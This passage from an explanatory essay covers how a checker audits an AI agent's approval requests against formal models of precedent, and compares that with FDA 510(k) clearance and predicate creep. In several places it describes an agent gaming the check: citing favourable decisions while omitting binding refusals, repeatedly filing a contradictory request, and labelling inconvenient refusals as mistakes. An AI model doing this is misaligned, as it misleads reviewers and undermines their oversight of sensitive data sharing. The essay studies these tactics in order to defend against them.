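An agent can also influence a check by choosing which decisions to mention. Suppose the record also contains K3, the decision from the earlier example in which a second reviewer, unaware of K1, refused {a, b, e, x} because the recipient was an outsider. N also has an outside recipient and has fewer safeguards than K3, so in the result model K3 forces refusal of N. If the agent cites K1 but omits K3, N will look as if it could be decided either way.

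Whichever standard it applies, the checker has to search every decision, refusals included. This holds even for a forced approval, where a single binding precedent is enough to force the outcome. Van Woerkom and colleagues prove that a record is consistent exactly when it never forces both outcomes for the same request. If the record is consistent, then, an approval that binds the new request settles the matter, whatever refusals the agent left uncited. But the cases that an agent cites can't show whether the whole record is consistent. K1 and K3, for example, force opposite outcomes for {a, b, x}.

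The search takes little computation. Canavotto proves that one comparison is enough for each past decision with the opposite outcome, and at most two for each with the same outcome, so CATO's 148 cases require at most 296 comparisons. A direct test of the reason model compares every set of pro factors with every set of con factors, which for CATO's 26 factors means about 67 million pairs.

Her generalised reason model also limits the damage from a contradiction, because it only forbids decisions that add a new inconsistency. Applied to K1, K2 and K3, it gives sensible answers:

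- {a, b, x} may go either way, because the two reviewers disagreed about exactly this kind of request.
- N must be refused, because approving it for any reason would add a conflict with K3.
- {e, y}, a request from inside the organisation for health records, stays open, because the disagreement about outsiders doesn't affect it.

Canavotto also proves that this model never requires both outcomes for the same request. An agent could still exploit the first answer by repeatedly requesting {a, b, x}, so the audit should report the contradiction even when the generalised model permits approval.

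Another response is to weigh the conflicting decisions. Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray, in *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge*, treat each applicable precedent as uncertain evidence, learn from data how reliable it is, and compute an outcome with a confidence score. This is a reasonable way to predict a court's decision, but for an audit it has the same drawback as a majority vote, because the agent can't work out from a 70% score for approval which reviewer to obey.

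### Withdrawn and mistaken decisions

Courts have better ways of dealing with K3. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) adds the dates of decisions and the hierarchy of courts to a formal model of precedent. The model can then identify decisions that don't bind later cases, either because a court with the authority to do so has overruled them or because they were made *per incuriam*, that is, in ignorance of a binding authority. The second reason applies to K3, because the second reviewer didn't know about K1, which required approval. If K3 doesn't bind, N is open again.

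A checker therefore needs to know when each decision was made, who made it and whether it still stands. A program can use the dates to find decisions that contradicted the record at the time. A person should then decide which of these decisions to disregard, because an agent would have an interest in calling an inconvenient refusal a mistake.

Mistaken approvals are harder to contain because later decisions can't weaken them. Van Woerkom and colleagues prove that in the result model, adding cases never removes a constraint. If a hurried reviewer approves a request without noticing the health records, a hundred careful refusals afterwards won't stop that approval from binding, though they may make the record inconsistent. An unusually lenient approval is also likely to be a landmark, since it binds requests that no earlier approval covered.

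Withdrawing a mistaken approval may not be enough. Suppose the reviewer approved N after accepting the agent's comparison with K1, and a senior colleague later withdraws K1. N still stands and forces approval of every request that K1 did, so withdrawing K1 alone changes nothing. Even an approval that forced nothing new when it was made can matter once the precedent behind it is withdrawn. The record should therefore list the precedents each approval relied on, so that withdrawing one reopens every approval that relied on it, directly or indirectly.

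### Medical devices cleared by resemblance

Since 1976, the 510(k) route in the United States has let a manufacturer sell a new medical device if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds it "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. According to FDA's draft guidance *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023), both devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions about safety and effectiveness, and the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate.

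The predicate may itself have reached the market by resembling an earlier device. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, describe how small differences can accumulate until a device has little in common with the one for which scientific evidence exists. They traced the ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot, and found 50 devices in 15 of FDA's product categories, including those for surgical sponges and operating tables. A change of category is only a sign that a device may have drifted from its predecessors, not evidence that it is unsafe.

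Lefkovich and Rothenberg also describe a metal hip implant whose manufacturer combined three features, each taken from a different predicate. The implant reached the market without clinical tests of the combination, and the manufacturer had to recall it because it shed particles. The formal models of precedent don't allow this kind of argument. Suppose a reviewer has approved {a, b, x} and {a, b, y}, where x is an outside recipient and y is the use of health records. Neither approval alone forces approval of N, which has both x and y, and in the reason model the two together don't force it either.

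*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) measured what happens when a predicate turns out to be faulty. It examined 156 devices that had a Class I recall, the FDA's most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. It traced predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those (44%) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Devices based on such predicates were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to have a later Class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). The association is strong, but some types of device may be prone to recalls whatever predicate the manufacturer cites.

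The law bars a device from serving as a predicate if FDA has removed it from the market or a judicial officer has ruled it adulterated or misbranded. Most recalls are voluntary, so the bar doesn't apply to them. The 2023 draft guidance advises manufacturers to avoid predicates with design-related recalls, but it isn't binding. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still lists it as "under construction".

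FDA has a serious defence of the route. Its reviewers examine test methods and performance data, so resemblance isn't the only evidence. In 2018, the agency also considered discouraging the use of old predicates. Nearly 20% of clearances then relied on one more than ten years old, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks to overhaul 510(k) program*. After public comments, FDA concluded that age was the wrong test, because an old implant may have a long record of safe use. A study reported by MedTech Dive supports this conclusion, finding that new devices citing older predicates were less likely to be recalled. According to MedCity News, the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, recommended abandoning the route in 2011, but FDA chose to amend it.

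Devices cleared through 510(k) also have a lower overall recall rate. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* found that the probability of a recall within nine years was 12.6% for 510(k) devices and 32.0% for devices that had gone through premarket approval, the more demanding route. This doesn't show that approval by resemblance is safer, because premarket approval is mainly for the riskiest devices.

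AI devices now use the route too. According to *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023), more than a third of the AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 descended from devices without AI. The AI's task often changed along the chain, especially in radiology, although few recalls so far may have involved the AI itself. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* looked at 24 devices for intensive care and found mostly small differences from their predicates, but three had predicates meant for other conditions, body parts or types of image. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found only three devices with studies of outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital, and gives reliance on predicates as one of several reasons.

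510(k) clearance is an imperfect comparison for an AI agent's approvals. Substantial equivalence tolerates differences in both directions, so the history of 510(k) shows the risk of loose standards but is weak evidence about a checker that accepts only forced approvals. A predicate must be legally on the market, so manufacturers argue only from approvals, whereas a case base also includes refusals. An agent can also file more requests in a day than a manufacturer files in years, so any drift could be much faster.

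The two also differ in how mistakes are discovered. A faulty device injures patients or breaks down, and FDA collects reports of both. If an organisation wrongly shares health records, it may never hear what the recipient did with them, and the approval will stay on record as a sound precedent. An organisation that lets an agent cite past approvals therefore has to look for its mistakes, for instance by having a second reviewer re-decide a sample of old requests without seeing the original outcomes.
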